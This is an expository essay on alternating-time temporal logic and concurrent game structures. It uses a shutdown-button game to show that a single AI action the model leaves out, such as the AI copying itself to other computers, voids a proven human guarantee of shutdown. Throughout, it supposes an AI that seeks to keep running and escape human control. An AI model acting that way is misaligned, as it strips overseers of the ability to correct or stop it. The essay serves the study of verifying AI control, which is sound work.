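# Modeling an AI's Open-Ended Actions in Concurrent Game Structures

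## Ability claims and the game models behind them

Coalition logic and alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) are formal languages for stating what a group of agents can bring about regardless of what the other agents do. Pauly devised coalition logic in *Logic for Social Software* (2001) to analyse social procedures such as voting rules. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman developed ATL in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (2002) for computer systems that interact with an environment they do not control. In one of their examples, the controller of a railway crossing can keep a train out of the gate however the train behaves. These languages can also be used to ask whether the people responsible for an AI system can switch it off, whatever the system does.

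A statement in either logic is true or false of a game model, which specifies the possible situations, the actions open to each agent in each situation, and the result of every combination of actions. "Whatever the system does" therefore means "whichever of its actions in the model the system takes". If an AI can take an action that the model omits, a guarantee may fail even though its proof is correct.

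### Concurrent game structures

The usual model for both logics is the concurrent game structure. In the definition that Alur and colleagues give, it has six parts:

- a number of players, at least one, which most later authors call agents;
- a finite set of states, each a snapshot of everything the model keeps track of;
- a finite set of propositions, which are simple statements such as "the system is off";
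- a labelling, which assigns to each state the propositions that are true there;
- for each agent and each state, a finite number of moves, at least one;
- a transition function, which assigns exactly one next state to each state and each combination of moves, one move per agent.

Alur and colleagues number the moves. Jamroga (2015), in *Logical Methods for Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*, calls them actions and names each one, which makes examples easier to read. The set d(a, q) contains the actions that agent a has in state q, which are called the agent's listed actions in that state.

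In each round, all agents choose an action at the same time, and the transition function determines the next state from these actions, where the next round begins. A coalition is any set of agents acting together, including a single agent. A joint action of a coalition assigns one action to each member.

*A minimal coalition logic* (2024) identifies three easily overlooked assumptions in the definition. The first is that every coalition always has an available joint action. The second is that any joint action of one coalition can be combined with any joint action of a disjoint coalition, so no agent can remove another's options within the same round. The third is that only one outcome is possible once all agents have chosen, so a modeller who wants chance in the model must add it as a further agent, much as Alur and colleagues treat a system's environment as a player.

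### A shutdown button as a game

A small example will serve throughout. It has two agents, a human and an AI, and three states. In "running" the AI system is operating normally. In "off" it has stopped. In "out of reach" it is operating somewhere that the human's controls do not affect. The human can press the shutdown button or wait, and the AI can work or pause. From "running", the next state is as follows:

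| | AI works | AI pauses |
|---|---|---|
| **Human presses** | off | off |
| **Human waits** | running | running |

Each of the other two states, "off" and "out of reach", leads only back to itself, whatever either agent does. Each state has one proposition of the same name, which is true only in that state. The structure has twelve transitions in total, one for each of the four combinations of actions in each of the three states.

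Three states describe any real computer system only coarsely. A finer model could distinguish a clean shutdown from a crash, or record what the AI was working on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasoning About Power in Games* (2017), the right level of detail depends on which properties of the game matter.

### Claims about one step

Coalition logic adds one kind of formula to ordinary propositional logic. Pauly writes it [C]φ, and it means that coalition C has a joint action that brings about a next state where φ holds. ATL expresses the same thing as ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ next φ, the notation used from here on. The exact condition is:

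⟨⟨C⟩⟩ next φ is true in state q if and only if **there is** a joint action of C such that, **for every** joint action of the agents outside C, φ is true in the next state.

Checking ⟨⟨human⟩⟩ next off in "running" means trying the human's actions one at a time. Pressing leads to "off" whether the AI works or pauses. These are the only AI actions listed, so the claim is true. In "out of reach" the claim is false, because neither human action leads to "off".

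Any statement of this form is an ability claim, whether it covers one step or many. An ability claim is a human guarantee when the coalition includes humans but not the AI. A human guarantee describes what the human could do, so it stays true even if the human never presses the button.

A second way to describe the same power uses only outcomes, not actions. A coalition is effective for a set of outcomes if it has a joint action after which every possible outcome lies in that set. In the example, each row of the table gives one such set: {off} for pressing and {running} for waiting. These are the smallest sets for which the human is effective in the state "running". The human is also effective for every larger set that contains one of them, because an action that forces the outcome into {off} also forces it into {off, out of reach}. The human is therefore effective for six of the eight possible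 sets of states, all except the empty set and {out of reach}.

For the AI, the sets come from the columns, and both columns contain "off" and "running". The smallest set for which the AI is effective is therefore {off, running}, meaning its choice between working and pausing makes no difference to the next state. Pauly calls this type of game a dictatorship because one agent can secure every outcome the game allows, whatever the others do. He adds that even a dictator may be unable to achieve some states. In this game, "out of reach" is such a state.

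The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ next φ is true exactly when C is effective for the set of states where φ holds. Effectivity makes a model easier to judge because it shows directly what each side can force. But it leaves out the actions, so someone who sees only the sets each side can force cannot tell which AI behaviours the modeller considered.

### Why the order of "some" and "every" matters

The condition for an ability claim first picks an action for the coalition and only then runs through the replies. Reversing the order gives a weaker condition. Suppose, as a variation on the example, that the AI draws power from one of two lines and the human can cut one of them. The system stops only if the human cuts the line in use:

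| | AI uses line 1 | AI uses line 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Human cuts line 1** | off | running |
| **Human cuts line 2** | running | off |

The human has an action that stops the system for each AI action, but no single human action stops it against both, so ⟨⟨human⟩⟩ next off is false. In Pauly's terms, α-effectivity requires one action that works whatever the others choose, while β-effectivity requires only that some action works against each of their choices. Ability claims use α-effectivity. β-effectivity would suit a human who always sees the AI's choice before acting, but players in a concurrent game structure move simultaneously.

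Goranko, Kuusisto and Rönnholm (2016), in *Game-Theoretic Semantics for Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, make the order of choices explicit by treating the check of an ability claim as a contest. A verifier, who wants to show that the claim is true, first chooses the coalition's actions. An opponent sees this choice and then chooses everyone else's actions. If a claim about what a human can guarantee passes this test, it holds even against an AI that predicts the human's action perfectly, provided that the AI responds with an action listed in the model.

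In the two-line game, the AI cannot ensure that it keeps running, since the human may cut whichever line it uses. The human cannot ensure that it stops either, though people may mistake the AI's inability for such a guarantee. Wang (2026), in *A Logic of Inability*, uses matching pennies, which has the same structure, to prove that one side's inability to secure a result does not give the other side the ability to prevent it. Wang connects inability with AI containment, where trust in a barrier depends on the contained system being unable to get around it. A proof that the AI cannot guarantee its own escape is useful, but it does not show that humans can prevent the escape. The converse does hold: if the human can ensure "off", the AI cannot ensure "not off", because the two actions together would have to produce a state that is both.

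### Claims about many steps

Shutdown may take more than one round, and some goals, such as never losing control, have no final round at all. ATL handles both by replacing single actions with strategies. A strategy for an agent is a rule that picks one of its available actions after every possible history of states, and a coalition's strategy consists of one such rule for each member. Once the coalition has fixed its strategy, the remaining agents can still act as they like, so the strategy leaves open a set of possible infinite sequences of states. The three claims that matter most here are then:

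- ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ next φ: C has a strategy such that φ holds in the second state of every sequence left open;
- ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ eventually φ: C has a strategy such that every sequence left open contains a state where φ holds, the starting state included;
- ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ always φ: C has a strategy such that φ holds in every state of every sequence left open.

ATL takes "until" as basic and defines "eventually φ" as "true until φ". In the shutdown example, ⟨⟨human⟩⟩ eventually off is true in the state "running" because the human can press at once. ⟨⟨human⟩⟩ always running is also true there because the human can wait forever. Both formulas can be true in the same state because each requires only that some strategy exist, and the two strategies can differ.

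A puzzle from Jamroga's book shows what strategies add. Two robots stand at a carriage on a circular track with positions 0, 1 and 2, numbered clockwise. One robot can push the carriage clockwise and the other anticlockwise, with equal force, so it stays put if both push or both wait. Neither robot can force the carriage to move, because the other can always match its action. But if the carriage starts at position 0, the first robot can keep it away from position 1 forever, though not by repeating a single action. It must wait at position 0, where pushing could move the carriage to position 1, and push at position 2, where waiting could let the other robot move it there.

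That strategy depends only on the current state. The definition allows strategies that depend on the full history, but Alur and colleagues point out that if any strategy secures an ATL goal of this kind, so does one that depends only on the current state. The strategy also assumes that the human always knows the current state, which matters more for human guarantees. Jamroga stresses that concurrent game structures cannot represent uncertainty, so every agent has this knowledge, and the human in the shutdown example can always tell "running" from "out of reach." Alur and colleagues also consider agents with partial information, for which the general problem of deciding whether an ATL claim holds is undecidable.

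### How a model checker computes a claim

A model checker is a program that takes a model and a formula and finds the states where the formula is true. For ATL, it relies on one operation, which Alur and colleagues call Pre. Given a coalition C and a set X of states, Pre(C, X) is the set of states from which C can force the next state into X. To find these states, the program uses the same test we used on the table, checking whether C has a joint action that leads into X whatever the other players do.

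"Next" claims need a single use of Pre. For "eventually", the program works backwards from the goal:

1. Start with the states where the goal already holds. For ⟨⟨human⟩⟩ eventually off, this is {off}.
2. Add every state from which the human can force the next state into the current set. Pressing does this from "running", so the set becomes {off, running}.
3. Repeat until nothing new appears. From "out of reach" no human action leads into {off, running}, so the program stops.

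The answer is {off, running}, so the claim is true in those two states and false in "out of reach". The method works because a coalition can eventually secure a goal exactly when the goal holds now or the coalition can force the next state to be one from which it can eventually secure the goal. If the program also records which action brought each state into the set, it returns a strategy along with the verdict. In this example, the strategy is to press in "running".

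The program checks "always" claims in the opposite direction, starting with a large set of states and shrinking it where necessary. To check that the human can always avoid "out of reach", it starts with the states that satisfy the condition, {running, off}, and removes any state from which the human cannot force the next state to be in the set. It removes neither state, so the claim is true in both.

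Alur and colleagues prove that the computation's running time grows in proportion to the number of transitions multiplied by the length of the formula. But Jamroga points out that the number of transitions can itself grow exponentially with the number of agents, since every combination of their actions needs an entry. Even so, Carlsen, Rasmussen and colleagues (2023), in *CGAAL*, present a working checker that explores only as much of the game as it needs to answer the question. In their tests it often ran ten to a thousand times faster than PRISM-games, a popular tool, though they add that the comparison is not entirely fair because PRISM-games is built for games with probabilities.

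### Where the model fixes the AI's options

The modeller supplies the AI's actions, not the logic or the checker. When Pre runs through the AI's replies in "running", it takes them from d(AI, running), where the modeller listed "work" and "pause" before the program started. The modeller also decided what those actions do, by writing "off" in both cells of the row for pressing. Choosing which actions belong in the list requires a judgement about the real system, made before any proof.

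Alur and colleagues give an example in which the truth of an ability claim depends on which moves the model includes. A process controls a variable x, and its environment controls a variable y; each variable is true or false. In one model the environment has two moves, "make y true" and "make y false". The other model adds two more, "give y the next value of x" and "give y the opposite value". Both models allow exactly the same sequences of states, so comparing those sequences would not reveal the difference. But the environment can keep x and y equal at all times only in the second model.

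The modeller also decides a larger question in the shutdown model, which is whether a running system can get out of reach. The model contains the state "out of reach", but the modeller filled in four cells of a table so that no combination of listed actions leads there from "running". The claim that a running system never gets out of reach is therefore true even for the empty coalition, meaning that nobody has to do anything to secure it.

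## How one unlisted AI action voids a human guarantee

In the shutdown model, the human can switch the system off because neither of the AI's two listed actions interferes with the button. A real AI may have other options, and a modeller who notices one can add it to the list. Two short proofs show that adding AI actions never strengthens a human guarantee, and that a single harmful action can make any human guarantee false unless the guaranteed goal is trivial.

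### Adding actions to a model

An extension of a model gives the AI additional actions in one or more states and changes nothing else. The agents, states, propositions and other agents' actions stay the same, and every combination of old actions leads to the same next state as before. The modeller only has to supply next states for combinations that include a new action. In a table like the ones above, an extension adds columns without changing the existing ones.

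The proofs rely on a definition from *Tableau-based decision procedures for logics of strategic ability in multiagent systems* (Goranko and Shkatov, 2018). The outcome of a coalition's joint action is the set of next states that can result from it, depending on what the remaining agents choose. A coalition is then effective for a set of states X if it has a joint action whose outcome lies inside X.

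The monotonicity result compares a model with any extension of it, in any state:

- A coalition without the AI gains no new sets for which it is effective, and may lose some.
- A coalition with the AI keeps every set for which it was effective, and may gain some.

To prove the claim about coalitions without the AI, take such a coalition C and one of its joint actions. C has the same joint actions in both models. Every reply that the other agents had in the old model remains available in the extension and leads to the same state, so the outcome in the extension contains the old outcome. If the extension's outcome lies inside X, so does the old one. C could therefore already force in the old model anything it can force in the extension.

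Now suppose that C includes the AI. C keeps all its old joint actions. Only the AI received new actions, so the agents outside C have the same replies as before. Any reply to an old joint action therefore completes a combination of old actions, which has the same outcome in both models, so C can still force whatever it could force before. C also has new joint actions, which may let it force further sets.

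The same reasoning applies to goals that take many steps. Because both models have the same states, they have the same histories, and a human strategy for one is also a human strategy for the other. Any sequence of states that can occur under a given strategy in the old model can also occur under it in the extension. So a strategy that guarantees reaching "off" in the extension also guarantees it in the old model.

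Conversely, a human guarantee that holds against a long list of AI actions also holds against any part of that list. Alur and colleagues make the related observation that if a component can secure a goal on its own, against any behaviour of its surroundings, it can still do so as part of a larger system.

### A single action that defeats every human move

Suppose the humans can guarantee from state q that a goal holds in the next state, and that the goal fails in some state w of the model. If we add one AI action at q that leads to w whatever the other agents do, then w becomes a possible outcome of every human joint action at q. No human joint action forces the goal any longer, so the guarantee is false. The same argument applies to any coalition without the AI, including the coalition of all the other agents.

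The proof needs a state in which the goal fails. The goal "running, off or out of reach" holds in all three states of the shutdown model, so no extra action can make it fail. But this depends on the modeller's choice of states. If the modeller adds a fourth, in which the AI has taken over the button and uses it to switch other systems off, the goal fails there and the proof applies. The only goals that hold whatever states are added are those true by logic alone, such as "off or not off".

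An "always" guarantee fails in the same way, because the next state is w. An "eventually" guarantee may survive a move to w, since the human may still be able to reach the goal from there. To defeat it, the modeller can let the new action lead from q back to q. If the goal does not hold in q, the AI can repeat the action forever and the goal is never reached. The AI can therefore defeat ⟨⟨human⟩⟩ eventually off without escaping, as long as it has some way to keep running while the human presses the button. If the goal already holds in q, "eventually" is true from the start, whatever the AI does.

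For any non-trivial human guarantee, there is therefore an AI action that would make it false if added to the model. Neither the logic nor the model checker can rule out that the real AI has that action.

### The shutdown example with a third action

Suppose the AI can also leave, by copying itself to computers elsewhere and stopping the original. The copying is fast enough to succeed even if the human presses the button in the same round. From "running", the table becomes:

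| | AI works | AI pauses | AI leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human presses** | off | off | out of reach |
| **Human waits** | running | running | out of reach |

The smallest sets the human was effective for were {off} and {running}. They are now {off, out of reach} and {running, out of reach}. Of the eight possible sets of states, the human was effective for six and is now effective for three: these two and the set of all states. The human has lost {off}, {running} and {off, running}, and without {off, running} can no longer even keep the system within reach. The AI goes from two sets to five, because it can now force {out of reach} and every set that contains it.

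The claims ⟨⟨human⟩⟩ next off and ⟨⟨human⟩⟩ eventually off are now both false in "running". The model checker's backward search now stops at {off}, because pressing in "running" fails if the AI takes the third action. The claim that a running system never gets out of reach was true in the old model even for the empty coalition, but it is now false too.

Whether a new action voids the guarantee depends on what the modeller writes in its column. If the copying were slow enough for pressing the button to interrupt it, the new column would have "off" in the top row and "out of reach" in the bottom row. Pressing would still secure "off", so the guarantee would hold. In this state, the model represents an AI action only as a column with two entries, one for each human action. Each entry can be any of three states, so there are nine possible columns. "Work" and "pause" have the same column, so the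 original model covered only one of the nine. Pressing is the only human action that could secure "off", and it fails in the six columns whose top entry is "running" or "out of reach". Any AI action with one of those columns voids the guarantee, whatever happens when the human waits.

When the human has several good options, the AI may need several replies, but no single reply has to work against every human action. In the game with two power lines, suppose the modeller had listed only "AI uses line 1". Cutting line 1 would then guarantee that the system stops. Adding "AI uses line 2" removes this guarantee, even though the human can defeat either AI action by cutting the right line. Goranko and Shkatov give the general condition: a coalition cannot force a goal in the next state exactly when each of its joint actions has a reply that leads outside the goal. To test a guarantee, a modeller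 can therefore take each human action that secures the goal and look for one unlisted reply that defeats it.

### Claims that survive added actions

Some conclusions drawn from an incomplete list are safe. Monotonicity means that if the AI can force something with its listed actions, it can still force it with more. Likewise, if the humans cannot force something against the listed actions, they cannot force it against a longer list. The four basic cases, all evaluated in "running", are:

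| Claim | Two AI actions | Three AI actions | Can added actions make it false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human can secure "off" next | true | false | yes |
| The AI cannot secure "out of reach" next | true | false | yes |
| The AI can secure "off or running" next | true | true | no |
| The human cannot secure "out of reach" next | true | true | no |

The two claims that fail are the ones someone would cite as evidence of safety. An incomplete list of AI actions can show that humans lack control, if the listed actions are real and the human's own list is complete, but it cannot show that humans have control. Even with a complete list, the AI's inability to secure "out of reach" would not show that humans could prevent it, and an unlisted action can make the inability claim itself false.

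The same proof with the roles exchanged shows that omitting a human action does not invalidate any guarantee the humans have in the model, because the real humans have more power than the modelled ones. A modeller who wants a trustworthy human guarantee can therefore list only the human actions that are certain to be available, but has to include AI actions even when their availability is uncertain.

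Negation reverses the effect of an extension, as the table shows. Nesting ability claims can combine opposite effects in one formula, so adding actions can make it true and then false again. For example, ⟨⟨human⟩⟩ next ⟨⟨AI⟩⟩ next out of reach means that the human can bring about a state where the AI can secure "out of reach". With the original two actions, the formula is false in "running", because the AI can secure "out of reach" only when it is already there, and the human cannot force it there. The formula becomes true once the AI can leave, because if the human waits, the next state is either "running" or "out of reach", and the AI can secure "out of reach" from both. Adding a fourth action by which the AI switches itself off, whatever the human does, makes the formula false again. The human can then no longer prevent the next state from being "off", from which the AI cannot get out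 of reach.

This happens because an extension enlarges the set of states where the inner claim holds but weakens the human's power to steer into that set, so the net effect depends on the model. When both effects change the claim's truth in the same direction, the result is predictable. For example, if the AI can bring about a state from which the human can never switch it off, ⟨⟨AI⟩⟩ eventually not ⟨⟨human⟩⟩ eventually off, that claim stays true under every extension. The claim that the human can keep the ability to switch the system off, ⟨⟨human⟩⟩ always ⟨⟨human⟩⟩ eventually off, can only change from true to false.

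### Why a formula cannot supply the missing actions

A modeller cannot deal with omitted actions by adding a formula which expresses that the AI's options exceed every finite list, because ATL has no such formula. *Complete axiomatization and decidability of alternating-time temporal logic* (van Drimmelen and Goranko, 2006) proves that ATL has the finite model property, which means that any formula true in some state of some model is also true in some state of a finite model. Suppose a formula were true only in models where the AI has infinitely many actions. If it were true anywhere, it would also be true in a finite model, where the AI has only finitely many actions, and this contradicts the assumption.

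The usual definition of a concurrent game structure allows only finitely many actions per state, so the question arises only under a wider definition. In *Reasoning about Strategies* (2017), Mogavero, Murano and colleagues use one that permits infinitely many actions. They note that ATL\*, which contains ATL, still needs only models with bounded branching. Van Drimmelen had already proved the corresponding result for ATL in *Satisfiability in Alternating-time Temporal Logic* (2003).

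Walther, Lutz and colleagues show in *ATL Satisfiability is Indeed ExpTime-Complete* how to build a finite model and how large it has to be. Their construction lists the one-step ability claims that matter to the formula, and in each state every agent votes for one of them. If all members of a coalition vote for the claim that they can secure a goal, that goal is made true in every state that can follow. The number of states is at most exponential in the formula's length. The number of claims and the number of options each agent needs grow only in proportion to that length, so a formula of moderate length never requires an AI with a vast number of actions.

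The shutdown model shows the same limitation more simply. "Work" and "pause" have identical columns, so deleting one changes no outcome for any coalition and no ATL formula's truth value. ATL formulas describe what agents can force, but not how many ways they have of forcing it.

More expressive logics can require infinitely many actions. Mogavero and colleagues study Strategy Logic, in which a formula can refer to individual strategies and pair two strategies of one agent with the same strategy of another. They construct a sentence that holds in a game where two players each choose a natural number and the next state depends on whether the first player's number is at most the second's. The sentence requires that every strategy of the first player has a higher one, where strategies are ordered by which replies they beat. A finite set always has a highest element in such an ordering, so the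 sentence is true only in models with infinitely many actions. Strategy Logic is so expressive that no algorithm can decide in general whether one of its sentences has a model, though such an algorithm exists for ATL\*.

Even that sentence would help little with the shutdown button. The number game has only three states, however many numbers the players can choose from, and a claim that the AI has infinitely many actions does not specify what any of them does. The shutdown model has only nine possible columns, and the difficulty is finding out which of them the real AI can produce. The modeller has to state and defend the assumption that the list is complete in ordinary words next to the model.

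### Different meanings of "vacuous"

People may call a guarantee that fails in this way vacuous, but the word has several meanings in this area, and the remedy depends on which one applies.

A conditional statement is vacuously true when its assumption is false. Stated in full, the shutdown guarantee is "if the AI takes only listed actions, the human can switch it off". When the real AI leaves, it takes an unlisted action, so the conditional is vacuously true. The proof is still correct, but the human can't switch the AI off. We call this a "vacuous guarantee". The remedy is to make the assumption true, for instance by listing more actions or by preventing the AI from taking unlisted ones.

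Under Beer and colleagues' definition of vacuity in model checking, a model satisfies a formula vacuously if some part of the formula could be replaced with anything and the formula would still be true. Kupferman and Vardi extended the idea to the richer temporal logic CTL\*. A typical case is "every request receives an answer" in a model where nobody ever makes a request. Similarly, in the shutdown model with two AI actions, the formula "whenever the system is out of reach, the human can switch it off in the next step" is true starting from "running". But the system never gets out of reach, so the formula would be true with any other ending.

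A tool that tests for this kind of vacuity could alert the modeller that no listed action leads out of reach. Beer and colleagues at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa reported in 1997 that typically a fifth of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs on a new hardware design. In their experience, a vacuous pass always revealed a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the environment. But in later studies cited by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues in *Vacuity in practice*, engineers did not regard every vacuity as a problem. Some definitions of vacuity also require slow algorithms to check.

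More importantly, the vacuity test does not detect this failure. The formula ⟨⟨human⟩⟩ next off passes the test because replacing "off" with "out of reach" makes it false in the two-action model, but an AI that can leave still voids the guarantee. The test checks the formula only against the transitions in the model, so it cannot account for transitions that the modeller left out.

A guarantee can also be empty because the modeller allowed for too many AI actions. Suppose that, to be safe, the modeller lists an AI action for each of the nine columns. The assumption that every real action matches a listed one is then true, at least as far as the three states can describe what happens. But either human action can now lead to any of the three states, so the human is effective only for the set of all states. The human can guarantee only that the system will be running, off or out of reach, which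 was already certain. This differs from a vacuous guarantee, which has a valuable conclusion but rests on a false assumption. To get a useful guarantee, the modeller needs grounds for excluding some of the columns, such as a limit on which parts of the state an AI action can affect.

### The objection that every model omits something

Engineers routinely rely on incomplete models. A model of a bridge leaves out most of what could happen to the bridge, yet few people conclude that the calculations are useless. Why should models of AI systems be held to a stricter standard?

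One unlisted action can void a guarantee partly because the AI may be searching for it. Suppose an unlisted action defeats the shutdown button, and a system stumbles on it by accident in one round out of 10,000. The button then works 9,999 times out of 10,000, which may well be better than the reliability of its wiring. Now suppose the system is an AI that looks for ways to keep running and has found this action. It can use the action in every round in which the human presses the button, so the button never works. The action's rarity limits the harm from accidents but offers no protection once the AI has found it. Having many rare omissions makes matters worse, because the AI needs to find only one.

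An ability claim has to hold against the most damaging reply, however unlikely that reply is. If the button only had to work most of the time, a model with probabilities could be used instead. The reason to prove an ability claim is that the AI might choose the worst reply for the human. If it might do so among the listed actions, there is no basis for assuming that it will find the unlisted ones only by chance.

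This matters even if the AI is not hostile, because any process that rewards a result can favour actions that produce it, including actions the designers did not think of. There is evidence of AI systems finding such actions. However, an AI may not discover every action available to it, and Wang notes that the logic of inability does not distinguish between an agent that lacks an action and one that is unaware of it. A model that lists "leave" gives the AI the power to leave from the first round, which overstates the power of a system that has not found out how. This errs on the side of safety, but it can make a workable shutdown procedure look hopeless.

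Nearly complete lists are available in some fields, even though the objection also assumes that complete ones never are. Alur and colleagues treat constructing a program from its specification as a question about a model that allows every possible input and output. If the environment can affect a circuit only through ten signals, each on or off, the modeller can include all 1,024 possible inputs per round. Someone could still heat the chip until it failed, but the list covers everything that can come in through the wires. An AI that writes and runs its own programs on a networked computer has no comparably short list of ways to affect the rest of the world.

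The objection is right that the real AI is only one of the possible extensions. The proof that every non-trivial guarantee fails in some extension allows AI actions to have any effect, including physically impossible ones. A computer without a network connection may be unable to copy itself anywhere, and a switch that cuts the mains supply may work regardless of what software is running. A modeller can therefore defend ⟨⟨human⟩⟩ next off without foreseeing every action, by showing that no action available to the real AI has one of the six columns in which pressing the button fails.

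## Deciding what to list as the AI's actions

To argue that no real AI action defeats the shutdown button, a modeller first has to decide what counts as an action. Suppose an AI emails a copy of its own program to an outside server. People can describe this act at three levels, and each level leads to a different list:

| Level | The email at this level | What a modeller can list in full | Where mistakes hide |
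|---|---|---|---|
| **Functional** | the AI leaves | nothing, except in very simple systems | missing names, and names that cover several effects |
| **Interface** | the AI sends this text to the mail tool | everything the AI can send, if it has no other channel | the transition function |
| **Effect** | the state changes from "running" to "out of reach" | every change that the model's states can express | the choice of states, and the reasons for excluding an effect |

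### Three levels of description

Functional actions are named for what the AI is doing, such as "comply", "stall" or "leave". "Work" and "pause" in the shutdown model are functional actions. A list of these is a good place to start because people can read it and argue about it. But the list is a guess, because the modeller writes down the behaviours that come to mind and the method has no test for whether the list is complete.

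A functional name can also hide an error in a listed action. The modeller assumed that pressing the button leads to "off" whenever the AI works. Suppose the AI's work is to maintain the software on its own server, and it replaces the program that responds to the button. This still counts as work, but pressing the button no longer leads to "off". The modeller therefore has to split "work" into two actions with different columns, and needs to know the effects of what the AI does to split it in the right place.

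Interface actions are what an AI can send through a defined channel. For a language model, these are tokens (words or pieces of words) and tool calls, which are requests for other software to run a search, a command or some other operation. The modeller can list them all, as long as the AI has no other channel. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the AI has 100,000 options each time it produces one.

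The difficulty is specifying what each action does. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^100, or 10^500, sequences of 100 tokens, and the transition function needs a next state for each sequence combined with each human action. A computer that had checked 10^18 sequences per second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10^36. Treating each token as a separate action does not help, because the state then has to record the text so far, which makes each sequence a separate state.

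In the shutdown model, all 10^500 sequences fall into the same nine columns, but the modeller lacks the rule that assigns each sequence to a column. Many sequences are computer programs, and Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, recall a standard result of computer science that nobody can predict the outcome of many programs without running them. A sequence's effect also depends on its surroundings, since the same command may delete a vital file on one machine and do nothing on another. The modeller's uncertainty is now in the transition function instead of the list of actions, and readers are less likely to notice it there. A wrong entry in the transition function can invalidate a guarantee, just as a missing action can.

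The condition about other channels can fail too. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Adrian Thompson configured a chip to tell two signals apart using an evolutionary algorithm, which improves designs by random variation and selection. After 5,000 generations, the chip did this perfectly. Thompson then disabled the circuit elements that had no connection to the main circuit, and performance got worse. The design relied on some kind of electromagnetic coupling between parts that the wiring diagram showed as separate.

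Effect-level actions are possible changes to the state, and the modeller leaves the means open. In the shutdown model, each of the nine columns is one such action. With ten states and four human actions, there would be 10^4 columns per state, which a computer can handle easily. The modeller can also divide the state into parts, such as the power supply, the network and the button, and assume that any AI action, whatever it is, can change only certain parts. This assumption is called an effect bound. In *Seven kinds of equivalent models for generalized coalition logics*, Chen and Ju (2025) study models in which each agent changes its own part of the state and the parts are independent. A shutdown model cannot fully divide the state between the agents in this way, because the human and the AI both influence whether the system runs.

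An effect-level list is complete only relative to the model's states. If the states record only whether the original server is running, an AI that copies itself elsewhere and then stops the original counts as "off". If the modeller excludes no effects, the human can guarantee nothing of interest. The guesswork now lies in these exclusions, each of which is a claim about what the real system cannot do, and an engineer can at least inspect them one by one.

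### Where the AI ends and its surroundings begin

Before listing an AI's actions, we have to decide which part of the world is the AI. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, use two imaginary agents to illustrate this problem. Alexei plays a video game that he affects only through the controller and sees only on the screen, so the game is a function from button presses to pictures. Emmy is inside the world she wants to influence. She is made of the same material as everything else there and has no well-defined inputs and outputs.

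Demski and Garrabrant observe that the leading theories of rational choice describe agents like Alexei. Their main example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which considers every computable environment but is uncomputable and so cannot be part of one. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) formalises the resulting failures and attempts to prove that they occur, mainly for a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions along with its observations. Concurrent game structures also describe agents like Alexei, and the set d(AI, running) is the controller. But a real AI is a program on a physical machine, and its actions may alter the machine, the program or the controller.

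Demski and Garrabrant point out that a large world may contain other copies of an agent, so what the agent controls depends on where one draws its boundary. Suppose again that the AI copies itself to another computer and stops the original. The next state is "off" if "the AI" means the process on the original server, but if it means any running copy, the next state is "out of reach" and the human guarantee fails. The events are the same either way, so anyone giving a guarantee must state what they counted as the AI.

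Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, developed mathematics for comparing such boundaries. A Cartesian frame has a set of options for an agent, another for its environment, and a function that assigns a possible world to each pair of options. The tables above have this form, with the human as the agent and everything else as the environment. In his *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant calls a set of worlds ensurable if it contains every world in some row, which is exactly what a one-step ability claim requires. He prefers this to a list of outputs because it avoids having to decide whether a speaker's output is the movement of the mouth or the words.

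Four operations change a frame:

- Committing removes some of the agent's options, so the table loses rows.
- Assuming removes some of the environment's options, so the table loses columns.
- Externalizing moves a choice from the agent to the environment.
- Internalizing moves a choice from the environment to the agent.

Listing only a few AI actions means assuming the AI won't take any others. Garrabrant gives the example of a person who can choose whether to carry an umbrella. If the table includes a column in which a meteor struck before she was born, she no longer fully controls anything. If we assume there is no meteor, she regains control. Similarly, the human controls shutdown if we assume the AI only works or pauses.

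Moving choices across the boundary between the AI and its surroundings sometimes makes no difference. For example, a modeller may count the software that executes a language model's tool calls as part of the AI or as part of its surroundings. The humans can guarantee the same outcomes either way, provided that the software keeps all its possible behaviours. An ability claim must hold for every combination of options available to those outside the coalition, and every pair of a model option and a software option remains a column.

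The modeller can change the result by writing the software's behaviour into the transition function. For instance, assuming that the software refuses every request to send files elsewhere deletes columns. The modeller can also change the result by giving the human control of the software, which adds the row "stop the AI through the software". That row is legitimate only if the AI cannot alter the software.

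Cartesian frames also connect the interface level with the effect level. Garrabrant and colleagues treat two frames as equivalent if they differ only in duplicate rows and columns. Removing the duplicates from a table with 10^500 columns would leave at most the nine effect-level columns of the shutdown model, but one would need to know the entries to do so. The theory helps people compare ways of dividing given sets of options, but someone still has to find the options. Garrabrant and colleagues recall a related question that Leonard Savage raised in decision theory about what guarantees that the best act in a simplified "small world" is also the best in a more detailed one.

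### Three rules that the list has to obey

The three assumptions built into every concurrent game structure also constrain the list. In *A minimal coalition logic*, Li and Ju call them seriality (every coalition can always act), independence of agents (available actions of different agents can always occur together) and determinism (each complete combination of actions has one outcome). They argue that each is too strong for some situations and present a logic without them.

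Seriality is the easiest assumption to accept. When a game of paper-scissors-rock is over, the players have no moves left, but a modeller can give them the single action "do nothing". Li and Ju see no serious problem with this device. Similarly, the shutdown model gives the AI actions in "off" that lead straight back to "off". The modeller should still check that nothing restarts a stopped system. If the AI can set a restart timer before it stops, the states have to record the timer.

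Determinism fails when chance is involved or when the model leaves out details. In one of Li and Ju's examples, an agent tilts a table with a vase on it, and the vase may or may not fall. The usual remedy is to add nature as an extra agent. Li and Ju find this odd in some cases, since nature does not seem to do anything when a vase thrown from a window breaks. Treating nature as an agent is still useful for stating what humans can guarantee, because nature is outside the coalition and so the guarantee has to hold however chance turns out.

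In models without determinism, a cell may contain several states, and a coalition secures a goal only if the goal holds in all of them. A modeller can use this to record ignorance. If nobody knows whether copying finishes before the button takes effect, the entry is {off, out of reach}. Pressing the button then no longer secures "off", which is correct until someone finds out which happens first.

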